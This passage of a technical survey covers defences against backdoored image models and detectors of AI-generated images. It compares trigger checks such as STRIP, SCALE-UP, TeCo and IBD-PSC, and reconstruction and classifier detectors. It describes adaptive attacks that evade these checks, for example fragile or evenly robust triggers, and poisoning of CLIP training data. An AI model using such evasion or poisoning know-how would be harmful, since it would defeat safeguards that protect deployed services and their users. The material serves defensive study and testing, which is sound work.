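Li and colleagues set a better example with their adaptive tests of TraceGuard. They repeated each test over three training runs and also measured the adapted attack's success without any filter. The unfiltered measurement is essential because the defender still succeeds if poisons evade a scan but no longer produce the attacker's answer.

After filtering, the tester has to retrain the model and measure the attack again, since the few remaining poisons may be enough for the attack to work. Deleting the same number of images at random is a useful comparison. When Yang and colleagues randomly deleted as many CIFAR-10 images from each class as SCR had removed, the attacks still succeeded 93.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% after SCR.

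The test should cover several poisoning rates, including rates below those in the original attack paper, and at least one imbalanced dataset. It should also include a dataset with no poisons, scanned at the same settings, to show how many clean images the developer would lose if there were no attack.

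## Checking images sent to a deployed model for triggers

A company that downloads a finished model, or pays to use one on someone else's servers, usually can't scan the training data. The model may contain a backdoor, but the backdoor does nothing until an image with the trigger arrives, so the company can check each incoming image for a trigger. It has to decide in a fraction of a second, without knowing what the trigger looks like.

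Most of these checks disturb the image or the model and test whether the model's answer changes. As in the PSBD scan, an answer that stays the same under a strong disturbance is suspicious, because it probably depends on a trigger rather than on the rest of the image.

### STRIP: blending the image with others

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, introduced one of the earliest checks of this type. It needs the model's class probabilities and a set of clean images:

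1. Blend the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen clean images.
2. Run the model on all N blends.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions, H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ, where pₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n.
4. Flag the image if H is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how unsure the model is. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 3.32 when ten classes are equally likely. Here is an example with two blends, using the frog and the white square that makes the model answer "airplane":

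| Blended with | Clean frog | Frog with white square |
|---|---|---|
| A truck | 50% frog, 50% truck: entropy 1 | 100% airplane: entropy 0 |
| A cat | 50% frog, 25% cat, 25% dog: entropy 1.5 | 90% airplane, 10% cat: entropy 0.47 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.23 |

To set the threshold, the defender computes H for clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results and picks the value that 1% of the distribution falls below. For a small patch on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 0.28, so STRIP would flag the second frog.

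The formula averages the model's uncertainty about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes. A model that confidently predicted a different class for every blend would therefore also score near 0.

With 100 blends per image and a 1% false positive rate, STRIP caught every triggered image in tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On MNIST it missed 1.85% of digits with a square trigger. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, where the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for ordinary classification.

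### SCALE-UP and TeCo: using only the predicted label

Many online services return a label without probabilities. SCALE-UP, from Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, works with these. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cutting off values above the maximum, and asks the model to classify the five brightened copies. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

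SPC(x) = (1/5) Σₙ 1[C(n·x) = C(x)]

Here C(x) is the label for image x, and the bracket is 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't. If only one of five copies of a clean frog image keeps the label "frog", the score is 0.2. If all five copies of a triggered frog image keep the label "airplane", the score is 1. The defender doesn't need clean images, although 100 per class can correct for classes whose labels are unusually stable.

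Guo and colleagues support the method with a theorem, but it assumes nearly as many poisoned training images as clean ones. The evidence that the method works at ordinary poisoning rates is therefore experimental. Brightening can also fail because it turns pale areas white, which can hide a white square trigger, and barely changes a clean picture that is already black and white.

TeCo needs only the model's predicted labels and no clean images. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) observed that a trigger tends to survive some kinds of corruption and fail under others, while the label of a clean image changes at about the same severity for most kinds. TeCo applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five severities. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the label, or 6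 if none does. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers.

With four corruptions, a clean image might give 3, 3, 4 and 3, for a score of 0.43. A triggered image might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, for a score of 2.28. At a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo would flag only the triggered image. That threshold classified about 79% of images correctly in the tests by Liu and colleagues, so a service with some clean images should use them to choose a better threshold.

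### IBD-PSC: disturbing the model

A defender who has the model's weights can check an image by changing the model instead of the image. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) changes batch normalization, a step in many networks that puts a layer's outputs on a common scale, multiplies them by a learned number γ and adds another, β. The method multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last few layers.

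The defender alters the model's layers one at a time, starting from the last and keeping earlier changes, until the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of a set of 100 clean images. That model and four more, each with one more altered layer than the one before, then classify every incoming image. IBD-PSC averages the probabilities these five models give to the class the original model predicted, and flags the image if the average exceeds 0.9. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 averages 0.3 and passes, while a triggered image might average 0.97.

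Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, increasing some of a model's parameters enough makes it assign every image to the attacker's class. If that class is airplane, the model changes its label for a clean frog image but still labels a frog image with the trigger as an airplane. Clean airplane images can also keep their label, so IBD-PSC can flag them by mistake. With a warp trigger, it wrongly flagged 69% of clean images in the target class and 8% in the other classes. With a patch trigger, it wrongly flagged only 0.2% of clean images in the target class.

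### Which triggers defeat each check

Hou and colleagues compared all four checks. Each cell gives the ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10, then on 200 classes of ImageNet. An input-aware trigger is a pattern that a network generates separately for each image.

| Check | Patch | Blend | Warp | Per-image pattern | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.36 / 0.77 | 0.96 / 0.53 |
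| SCALE-UP | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.32 |
| TeCo | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.68 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| IBD-PSC | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.99 |

IBD-PSC scores highest in its own paper, as new methods usually do, but it also has the most access to the model. Results for the other methods vary between papers. Guo and colleagues measured 0.92 for SCALE-UP on warped CIFAR-10 images, while Hou and colleagues measured 0.67. STRIP scored 0.96 on input-aware triggers in the table, but 0.28 on CIFAR-10 in tests by Liu and colleagues, who used a different network. A score that far below 0.5 means STRIP usually rated clean images as more suspicious than images with triggers. Across the papers, though, STRIP is consistently close to guessing, or worse, on warped CIFAR-10 images.

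The main tests of TeCo and IBD-PSC also used models with 10% of their training data poisoned, far more than many attacks need. Hou and colleagues tested rates as low as 2% and still measured at least 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP at rates as low as 0.4%, where its ROC-AUC was above 0.8 for all triggered images and above 0.95 for those that fooled the model.

STRIP works poorly against source-specific triggers, which activate the backdoor only in images from certain classes. For example, blending a frog image with a truck image makes the frog fainter, and the backdoor may need both the frog and the square trigger to activate. Gao and colleagues found that clean and triggered images then had overlapping entropies, so a threshold set from clean images alone was ineffective. They left this problem to future work.

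**Fragile triggers.** SCALE-UP fails if the trigger stops working when the image is brightened. Guo and colleagues built such a backdoor, and SCALE-UP's ROC-AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.47. However, slight random noise disabled most of these triggers, so a defender could also add noise to every image.

**Evenly robust triggers.** TeCo detects triggers that survive some image corruptions better than others. A trigger that survived every corruption at every severity would score 0, like a perfectly consistent clean image. Liu and colleagues trained models to reduce this unevenness. With a per-image pattern on CIFAR-10, TeCo's ROC-AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while the attack still succeeded 92% of the time and accuracy on clean images fell only from 93% to 90%. Evading TeCo weakened the attack very little in this case, although they argue that evasion does weaken it. The approach worked badly on two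 other datasets, where TeCo still reached 0.91.

An attack can also remove the entropy difference that STRIP relies on. In one test by Gao and colleagues, triggered and clean images had about the same entropy, and the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But the clean images then had entropy above 3.0, compared with the usual average of about 1, which a defender would notice when setting the threshold. IBD-PSC held up best in its adaptive tests, where its lowest ROC-AUC was 0.82, against a warping trigger.

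In the adaptive tests of SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC, the attacker controlled both the training and the data. This is realistic for a downloaded model, because whoever published it also trained it.

### Checking images sent to CLIP

Huang and colleagues note that poisoning 0.01% of a CLIP model's training data can be enough to give it a backdoor. STRIP and SCALE-UP, which were made for ordinary classifiers, do little better than chance at detecting triggers in images sent to such models.

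Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, use the captions instead. They found that a clean picture of a banana is close to "a photo of a banana" and also to other ways of saying it. A triggered picture is close to the exact caption the attacker used but far from its paraphrases. Papernotes' summary of the same title, which is unofficial, describes these steps:

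1. Find the caption that CLIP matches to the image.
2. Write variants of it by paraphrasing, translating and changing the font, and compute their text features.
3. Fit a low-dimensional flat surface through these features and the original caption's.
4. Starting from the original caption, move past the variants and sample points there, keeping those about as similar to the caption as the variants are.
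5. Flag the image if its average distance from the sampled points is above a threshold set with a few clean images.

In two dimensions, the caption might lie at (0, 0) and the sampled points around (4, 0). A clean image at (2, 2) is about 2.8 from both. A triggered image at (−1, 1) is detectable because it is 1.4 from the caption but 5.1 from the sampled points.

The method's average ROC-AUC over seven attacks was 0.92 on ImageNet, and 0.86 and 0.87 on two collections of drawings and other unusual renderings. On ImageNet, SCALE-UP averaged 0.58 and STRIP averaged 0.46. The direction in step 4 is essential. Sampling on the opposite side of the caption lowered the ROC-AUC for a warping attack from 0.93 to 0.25.

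An earlier check, *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024), relies on the observation that changing the description of a class has little effect on how well a triggered image matches it. This seems to contradict the observation above, but both can hold if a triggered image is far from every text except the attacker's caption, because good and bad descriptions then match it about equally poorly. Both checks would fail if a backdoor tied the trigger to the caption's meaning as well as its wording.

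### Computing cost and false alarms

Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences almost never report running time or memory use, but the number of extra forward passes (runs of an image through the model) is easy to work out. For a service that receives a million images a day:

| Check | Needs from the model | Clean images | Extra passes per image | Extra passes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
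| STRIP | Class probabilities | A small set | 10 to 100 | 10 to 100 million |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | None | 5 | 5 million |
| TeCo | Labels | None | Up to 75 | Up to 75 million |
| IBD-PSC | Weights | 100 | 5 | 5 million |
| Song and colleagues | Image and text features | A small set | None | None |

The last method needs text features for the caption variants, but a service with a fixed list of classes could compute them once and reuse them. Each image would then need only its usual pass through the model and some distance calculations.

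Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP slows classification by only about 5%, because a graphics card can process the five extra copies of each image together. That holds when the card has spare capacity. A busy service would need up to six times as much computing, and a company that pays per query would pay for six queries per image.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Hou and colleagues give separate false positive rates for the target class and the other classes on CIFAR-10. If all ten classes are equally common and nearly all images are clean, those rates produce this many false alarms a day:

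| Trigger the model has learned | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 334,000 | 17,000 |
| Blend | 232,000 | 42,000 |
| Warp | 330,000 | 143,000 |
| Per-image pattern | 280,000 | 23,000 |

On a million images, STRIP at a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms, provided the incoming images resemble the clean ones used to set its threshold. If 100 of the million images carried a patch and IBD-PSC caught them all, it would flag about 17,000 images, of which only about one in 170 would contain a trigger. A service could run TeCo on just those 17,000 images, which would take at most 1.3 million passes, and act only when both methods flag an image.

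### What to do with a flagged image

A deployed system can refuse any image that the check flags. This is reasonable where a mistake is dangerous and a genuine user can easily try again, as at a door with face recognition. Elsewhere, thousands of wrong refusals a day would be hard to justify. An attacker can also learn from refusals which triggers the check catches.

**A person can review flagged images.** A reviewer can see that the model has wrongly called a frog an airplane, even if the trigger is a warp too faint to notice. At ten seconds per image, 17,000 alarms a day would take about 47 hours to review, so this suits services that handle few images or whose mistakes have serious consequences.

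The service can purify an image by adding noise, blurring it or reconstructing it, then classify the result. This can make the model less accurate on clean images, but if the service purifies only flagged images, the rest are unaffected. Abbasi and colleagues warn that triggers designed to survive transformations can get past such defences.

Refusing or purifying an image leaves the backdoor in the model, so the service should store each flagged image with the model's answer and look for patterns. Many wrong answers in one class, especially on pictures with the same odd mark, are strong evidence of a backdoor. A cluster of correct answers may only reflect the high false positive rate in the target class. In *Backdoor Defense via Test Time Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2024) use the triggered images they detect to remove the backdoor from the model.

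A confirmed backdoor doesn't prove that someone poisoned the training set, because an attacker can also alter a finished model's weights. If the developer has the training data, the next step is to scan it, which IBD-PSC can also do. Hou and colleagues tested it against three attacks on CIFAR-10, and it found all the poisoned images with almost no false alarms. After they deleted the flagged images and retrained, the attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time.

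## How synthetic images are recognised from the image alone

Passive detectors identify synthetic images by the traces that generators unintentionally leave in them. They are useful because checks for triggers aren't designed to find synthetic images, and many such images carry no watermark or signed metadata.

### What generators leave behind

Most image generators start with a small grid of numbers and later enlarge it to full size, a step called upsampling. Suppose a generator has a row of three values, 10, 20 and 40. The simplest way to double its width is to repeat each value, which gives 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40. The next layer combines neighbouring values using the same formula at every position. If it averages each value with the one to its right, the row becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, and every second value is exactly halfway between its neighbours. A camera's sensor and software also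 create relations between the pixels in a photograph, but there is no reason to expect this particular one.

Real generators use many layers and learned formulas, so the relation is fainter and more complicated. It still repeats across the whole image, and this repetition adds extra energy at particular frequencies.

A second trace comes from the decoder, the network that forms the last part of a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. A latent diffusion model, such as the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion, does this on a compressed version of the image, which the decoder then expands into pixels. Every image from the model is therefore limited to what the decoder can produce.

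Yan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Sanity Check for AI-Generated Image Detection*, also note that a camera adds random noise when it captures a scene, while generated images are often too smooth. They list content errors that generators make, such as impossible perspective, inconsistent lighting or penguins on an African grassland.

### Trained classifiers

The most direct approach is to train an ordinary classifier to label images as real or synthetic. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) made this approach popular. Its classifier was trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from a single generator, ProGAN. ProGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator that makes an image in a single pass. The classifier also recognised images from other GANs, which suggested that GAN images share detectable fingerprints.

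This did not last, as the paper had warned it might not. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same kind of classifier, trained on images from ProGAN and an early Stable Diffusion model, flagged only 11.6% of synthetic images and 1.8% of real ones on a broader test set. A classifier trained this way can rely on whichever trace best separates its training images, and it then classifies any image without that trace as real.

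### Relations between neighbouring pixels

Later methods train the classifier to detect a trace that many generators should share. Several use the frequency spectrum, but its patterns differ between GANs, so a classifier that learns one generator's pattern can miss images from another. In *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare neighbouring pixels instead. Their method, NPR, divides the image into blocks of two by two pixels, because most generators double the image size at each upsampling step. It subtracts the first pixel of each block from all four, so a block with values 100, 103, 101 and 104 becomes 0, 3, 1 and 4.

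The subtraction removes overall brightness and much of the subject matter, and a small classifier learns from the remaining differences. Tan and colleagues trained the classifier only on ProGAN images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, but it also worked on images from diffusion models, which share little with ProGAN except upsampling.

AIDE, a detector by Yan and colleagues, uses both pixel traces and the content of the image. It cuts the image into patches, picks those with the most and the least fine detail, and filters them to bring out the noise. It then combines the result with CLIP features of the whole image, which describe what the picture shows.

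### Reconstruction: asking a generator to copy the image

Reconstruction methods pass an image through a generator and measure how much it changes. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, do this with a diffusion model:

1. Run the model in reverse to find the noise from which it would have produced the image. Call this step I.
2. Generate an image from that noise. Call this step R.
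3. Take the difference at every pixel, DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|.
4. Train a classifier on these difference images.

The rebuilt image is always one that the diffusion model can make. A synthetic image is already close to such an image, so rebuilding should change it little, while a photograph should change more.

AEROBLADE needs neither the noise nor a trained classifier. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, use only the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, which consists of the decoder D and an encoder E that compresses images. The error is

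Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

where d is a distance called LPIPS. It compares the responses of an image-recognition network to the two pictures, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do.

A tiny autoencoder shows why a generator rebuilds its own images more accurately than real ones. Suppose the encoder E compresses two pixels to their average and the decoder D outputs that average twice, so D's two output pixels are always equal. A synthetic pair (6, 6) compresses to 6 and comes back as (6, 6), with no error. A real pair (5, 9) compresses to 7 and comes back as (7, 7), so each pixel is off by 2. Real autoencoders lose far less, but a photograph still contains some fine detail that the decoder can't produce.

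Since the defender doesn't know which generator made an image, AEROBLADE tries several autoencoders and flags the image if the smallest error is below a threshold. With three autoencoders and a false positive rate of 5%, it caught at least 96% of the images from each of seven generators.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of autoencoder. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.1, average precision was 0.99 with that model's own autoencoder and 0.72 with Stable Diffusion 2's. Average precision summarises precision over all thresholds; here 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. The commercial service Midjourney keeps its autoencoder private, but it is probably similar to Stable Diffusion 2's, which rebuilt at least 99.5% of Midjourney images better than the other two autoencoders did.

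Ricker and colleagues also tried adding steps of the diffusion process, as DIRE does. One or two steps made almost no difference, and more made detection worse, which suggests that the trace useful for detecting these images comes from the decoder. The method is weakest on simple pictures such as logos, because an autoencoder rebuilds flat areas well whether they are real or not. In a photograph with one generated region, a map of the reconstruction error shows roughly where that region is.

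*Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that reconstruction methods are limited by the computation needed to run a diffusion model and by their dependence on which model does the reconstruction. *LaRE²* (2024) reports that DIRE takes more than two seconds per image on one V100 graphics card. At that rate, processing LAION-400M would take about 25 years. To reduce this time, LaRE² measures the error of a single denoising step on the compressed image. *FIRE* (2024) keeps the full reconstruction but looks for the frequencies that a diffusion model has trouble reconstructing.

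### Linear classifiers on frozen encoders

A network trained from scratch to separate ProGAN images from photographs may learn to recognise only ProGAN's images. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) avoids this by using features from CLIP's image encoder, which was not trained to detect synthetic images, and keeping the encoder's weights frozen. The method, UnivFD, uses these features either to label an image by its nearest neighbours among known real and synthetic images or to train a linear classifier. On unseen families of generators, it was 25 to 30 percentage points more accurate than earlier classifiers.

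SSAFE does the same with a newer encoder, PE-Core. If f is the vector of features, the score is

h(x) = σ(w · f + b)

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b. With two features, f = (0.6, 0.8), w = (5, −2) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 1.6 − 1 = 0.4 and the score is 0.60. SSAFE flags images that score at least 0.5.

Lee and colleagues compared several encoders before choosing one. Those trained on both images and text already separated real from synthetic images much better than those trained on images alone. This may be because web captions sometimes mention how a picture was made, though that would need testing.

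### Models that reason about the picture

A vision–language model can answer questions about an image in words, so it can look for errors of content directly and give a reviewer its reasons. Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, trained one called MIRAGE-R1 to respond in four stages:

1. **Impression:** a quick answer, real or synthetic.
2. **Reasons:** an explanation of that answer.
3. **Reflection:** a search for mistakes in the explanation.
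4. **Answer:** the final verdict.

MIRAGE-R1 usually stops after the first stage, where it gives a quick answer. It continues only if the entropy of that answer, the measure of uncertainty that STRIP uses, is above 0.96. The maximum for two possible answers is 1, and an entropy above 0.96 means that the model gives its quick answer a probability of less than about 62%. A tenth of the images used to set this limit exceeded it.

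The model is first trained to imitate written examples, 70% of which begin with a wrong impression so that it learns to correct itself. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. Part of the reward, 1 − cos(πp/2), where p is the probability given to the correct label, is meant to make the model's confidence in its quick answer match its accuracy. The formula doesn't seem suited to that purpose. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70 if it reports 100% confidence, but only 0.41 if it reports 70%.

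On images from a website not used in training, most of MIRAGE-R1's improvement over a version trained without reasoning was present before it wrote any explanation. The version trained without reasoning was 69.1% accurate. MIRAGE-R1 reached 76.6% with its quick answer alone, 78.1% when it always continued to the final answer, and 78.5% when it continued only if unsure.

Reviewers should also be careful with MIRAGE-R1's explanations, because the model learned from arguments written for a known answer. Xia and colleagues had another model, QvQ-Max, write the training examples after telling it the correct label. Without the label, QvQ-Max recognised fewer than 3% of the synthetic images in the main test set.

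Other tests suggest that reasoning can hurt a model that hasn't been trained for this task. *Mirage* (2025), a separate dataset with almost the same name, found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy, and that vision–language models do well on images with visible flaws but struggle with those without. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same model with and without extended reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a ROC-AUC of 0.61 with extended reasoning and 0.71 without it.

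### When a detector learns the wrong thing

A trained detector can use any difference between its real and synthetic training images, even one unrelated to generation. DIRE is the clearest example. Ricker and colleagues examined its published files after it labelled almost every image synthetic in their comparison. The software had saved each difference image in the format of its source, so those for photographs were JPEGs, which lose some detail in compression, and those for synthetic images were PNGs, which lose none.

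On these files, DIRE's classifiers were at least 99.6% accurate. When Ricker and colleagues saved the synthetic difference images as JPEGs of the same quality and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 50% because the classifiers labelled almost every image as real.

The researchers confirmed that the classifiers were detecting the file format, using 1,000 difference images that all came from synthetic images, half of them relabelled "real". With every file saved as a PNG, the classifiers scored about 50%, as they should. After the researchers converted the "real" half to JPEG, accuracy rose to at least 99.7%. Anyone who trains a detector can run the same test with a few hundred images.

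Size and quality can mislead a detector in the same way. Many training sets combine photographs from old collections such as ImageNet with synthetic images from newer generators, whose output is sharper. A detector can then learn to treat sharp images as synthetic. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on one such set, and it wrongly flagged 58% of the social media photographs they tested.

Subject matter is another shortcut. Dragons and spaceships appear more often in generated images than in photographs, so a detector can score well by recognising those subjects.

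### Matching the real and synthetic halves

The remedy is to make the two halves of the training set alike in everything except how the images were made. REALIS, a set of 1.43 million images covering 42 generators, shows what this takes. Gushchin and colleagues built it as follows:

1. Start with 13 million web images and remove duplicates, small images, watermarked stock photographs and pages of text. This left 2.9 million.
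2. Have a vision–language model describe each photograph, and a language model shorten the description to a prompt of about 35 to 50 words. The prompt may not add details or words of praise.
3. Give the same prompt to three or four randomly chosen generators, without adjusting it for any of them.
4. Set limits on brightness, complexity, sharpness and similar properties from the photographs, and apply them to both halves. Remove failed generations too.
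5. Keep each photograph and its synthetic counterparts together, either all in the training set or all in the same test set. Otherwise a detector could meet near-copies of its training images in the test.

The researchers also made processed copies of the test images, using 35 kinds of change such as blurring and repeated compression. They saved all of these copies as JPEGs at quality 95, so a detector can't use the final format to tell real images from synthetic ones. It might still be able to use signs of earlier compression, since most photographs on the web have already been compressed.

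Some differences between the real and synthetic images remain after this work. One generator, Kandinsky 5, produced no images with a width between 1.35 and 1.5 times the height, so a detector could use an image's shape as evidence. Cropping both sets to the same shape would remove that clue. *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B-Free that matches the two sets more closely by generating a controlled counterpart of each real image.

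DIRE did much better after training on REALIS, with a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on the test images and 0.78 on the processed copies, where the published version had scored 0.41. Reconstruction error therefore seems to contain useful information, although the first classifiers trained on it had learned something else.

### How many images and generators a detector needs

One view is that the synthetic images in a detector's training set should come from many varied generators. Community Forensics, a dataset by Park and Owens, has 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators. According to Gushchin and colleagues, it showed that detectors do better on unfamiliar generators when the number and variety of generators in their training set increase.

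Lee and colleagues argue for a small, carefully chosen set of images. They compute the features of images from every available generator, measure how far apart the generators are, and group similar ones. They then pick the generators in each group that differ most from one another and draw images from these at random. This reduced a pool of 50,000 images from 28 sources to 10,000 images from eight.

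SSAFE was also trained on subsets of OpenFake, a dataset of about four million images. With 30,000 images, it narrowly beat a detector trained on the full dataset, with an F1 score (which combines precision and true positive rate) of 99.3% against 99.2%. But the two detectors used different networks, and PE-Core had already learned from a huge collection of captioned images. The result shows that a detector with a good encoder needs few labelled examples, but a network without one may still benefit from the rest of the dataset.

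A second experiment is more informative because only the training set changes. Lee and colleagues tested SSAFE on recent photographs and on images from 28 recent generators:

| Training set | Images | Generators | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGIBench | 288,000 | 2 | 78.4% | 34.4% |
| OpenFake subset | 50,000 | 35 | 94.9% | 70.3% |
| Full pool | 50,000 | 28 | 95.3% | 3.2% |
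| Curated | 10,000 | 8 | 94.4% | 1.7% |

Training on images from 28 or 35 generators instead of two raised the true positive rate by about 17 percentage points, which fits the finding from Community Forensics. The curated set achieved nearly the same gain with eight generators, so variety seems to matter more than the number of generators. However, training on the curated set gave worse results for some commercial generators, such as Ideogram, where the true positive rate was 72.4%, compared with 99.9% after training on OpenFake.

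The false positive rates depend on the photographs. Models trained on OpenFake wrongly flagged less than 1% of that dataset's own photographs, but 70.3% of those in this test. Models trained on the last two training sets, which include recent high-resolution photographs, had far lower false positive rates. Some of that difference may be due to overlap, because the training and test photographs came partly from the same two websites, Pexels and Pixabay. A developer should therefore include real images from their own sources in the training set and test on images from sources they left out.

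### Updating a detector

New generators appear every few months, and an old detector may miss their images. To cover a new generator, AEROBLADE needs only that generator's autoencoder, if the owner publishes it. A trained detector needs example images from the new generator, but training on those alone can make it worse at detecting images from older generators, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

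Pantsios and colleagues propose regular updates that combine three sources:

- **New generators.** They made 5,439 images with 19 recent models, usually about 300 from each.
- **Images in circulation.** These show how people edit, compress and repost synthetic images, which a developer's own samples don't.
- **A replay buffer.** This is a sample of the data from earlier rounds, and it keeps the detector from forgetting.

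They collect the second group automatically from fact-checking articles. A language model picks out articles that mention AI-generated images and describes those images, then a vision–language model finds the matching pictures on the page. In 2025 this produced 2,884 images from 3,841 articles. About 92% of the selected images were correct in a manual check, which would leave roughly 230 wrong ones in the set. The method also looks for real photographs that resemble each synthetic image, so that the new data doesn't introduce a difference in subject between real and synthetic images.

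The updates raised the average accuracy of two existing detectors by 9.1 and 8 percentage points. However, a detector that updates itself from the web can also be poisoned, so its developer should scan each new batch before training on it.

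## How accurate synthetic-image detectors are, and what defeats them

Papers on synthetic-image detectors often report accuracy above 95%, but usually on test images that resemble the detector's training images. Dataset builders also encounter some images from generators newer than the detector and many that websites have compressed or resized, and a few people alter images to avoid detection.

### Downloaded detectors, used as they are

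In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 published versions of 16 detectors on 12 datasets, with images from 291 generators. They did not retrain the detectors and used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. The abstract reports a mean accuracy of 75.0% for the best detector, Community Forensics, and 37.5% for the worst, an old classifier trained on GAN images.

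Images from recent commercial generators were much harder to detect. Averaged over all detectors, accuracy was 18% on Firefly v4, 21% on Flux Dev and 24% on Midjourney v7, compared with 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Accuracy on images from a single generator is the true positive rate, so figures below 50% don't necessarily mean that the detectors are worse than guessing. A detector that calls every image real scores 50% on a test set that is half real images, but 0% on images from a single generator. The 21% for Flux Dev means that the detectors missed 79% of its images, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

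The same effect probably explains some very low scores on whole datasets, such as UnivFD's 0.2% on one of them. The paper describes its test sets as balanced, but to score 0.2% on a balanced set, a detector would have to misclassify nearly every real image as well as nearly every synthetic one.

There are other reasons to treat the headline figures with caution. The mean for Community Forensics is 75.0% in the abstract, 78.0% in a summary table and 81% in an average of the full results. The full results also include two other versions of the detector that the summary leaves out, which averaged 88% and 94% (the latter on 11 datasets). The paper wrongly lists UnivFD, which uses CLIP features, as a frequency detector, and treats SAFE and FatFormer, two separate detectors, as one. Four of its authors have addresses at scam.ai, a detection company that could benefit if free detectors look weak.

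The finding that rankings are unstable is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on any single average. Ren and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked on each pair of datasets. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.01 to 0.87. Training data also mattered a lot. On a set of images from 46 generators, AIDE scored 53.5% when trained on the varied GenImage collection and 4.7% when trained on ProGAN.

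### New generators

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained 11 detectors on the same images, with synthetic ones only from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their benchmark, AIGIBench, has 25 test sets, including images from newer generators, deepfake face swaps, and synthetic pictures from social media.

SAFE (not to be confused with SSAFE) did best, with a mean accuracy of 79.9%, a true positive rate of 63.0% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. It flagged 99.8% of images from FLUX.1-dev and 97.2% from Midjourney v6, but only 1.8% from DALL-E 3. All three are newer than the generators in its training set. Evidently, a detector can recognise images from a generator it wasn't trained on, provided they contain the traces it was trained to detect.

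The 11 detectors flagged an average of 75% of the FLUX.1-dev images, far more than the 21% that Ren and colleagues found for apparently the same generator. The detectors' training differed, but the image files and how the researchers prepared them may also have mattered. SAFE wrongly flagged 37% of real images when Li and colleagues resized the images to fit the network, but only 3% when they cropped them instead. The share of synthetic images it caught hardly changed, at 67% with resizing and 63% with cropping. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and SAFE relies on the relations between them.

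REALIS has newer generators and more closely matched images. Its hardest part, REALIS-Expert, covers 16 generators, nine of them proprietary. To choose the images, Gushchin and colleagues described each one by its content, quality and structure. They estimated how densely real and synthetic images occur around it in this space, and kept it only if

|log(p_real / p_synthetic)| ≤ 0.5

so that neither kind was more than about 1.65 times as common as the other. This step lowered the average ROC-AUC of existing detectors only from 0.826 to 0.809. Restricting the set to the strongest generators then lowered it to 0.723, so the choice of generator had a much larger effect than the choice of subject.

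Retraining on REALIS improved the detectors' results, and the best retrained detector, DMID, reached 0.985 on the ordinary test set and 0.92 on REALIS-Expert. But results still varied widely between generators. The retrained detectors' average ROC-AUC was 0.86 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 0.64 for Kandinsky 5, neither of which was in the training set.

A generator's absence from the training set did not by itself make its images hard to detect. On the ordinary test set, the retrained detectors averaged 0.865 for generators they had trained on and 0.853 for those they hadn't. Better-looking images weren't always harder to detect. Automated judges of image quality ranked HiDream-I1 first among the open generators, yet its images were comparatively easy to detect.

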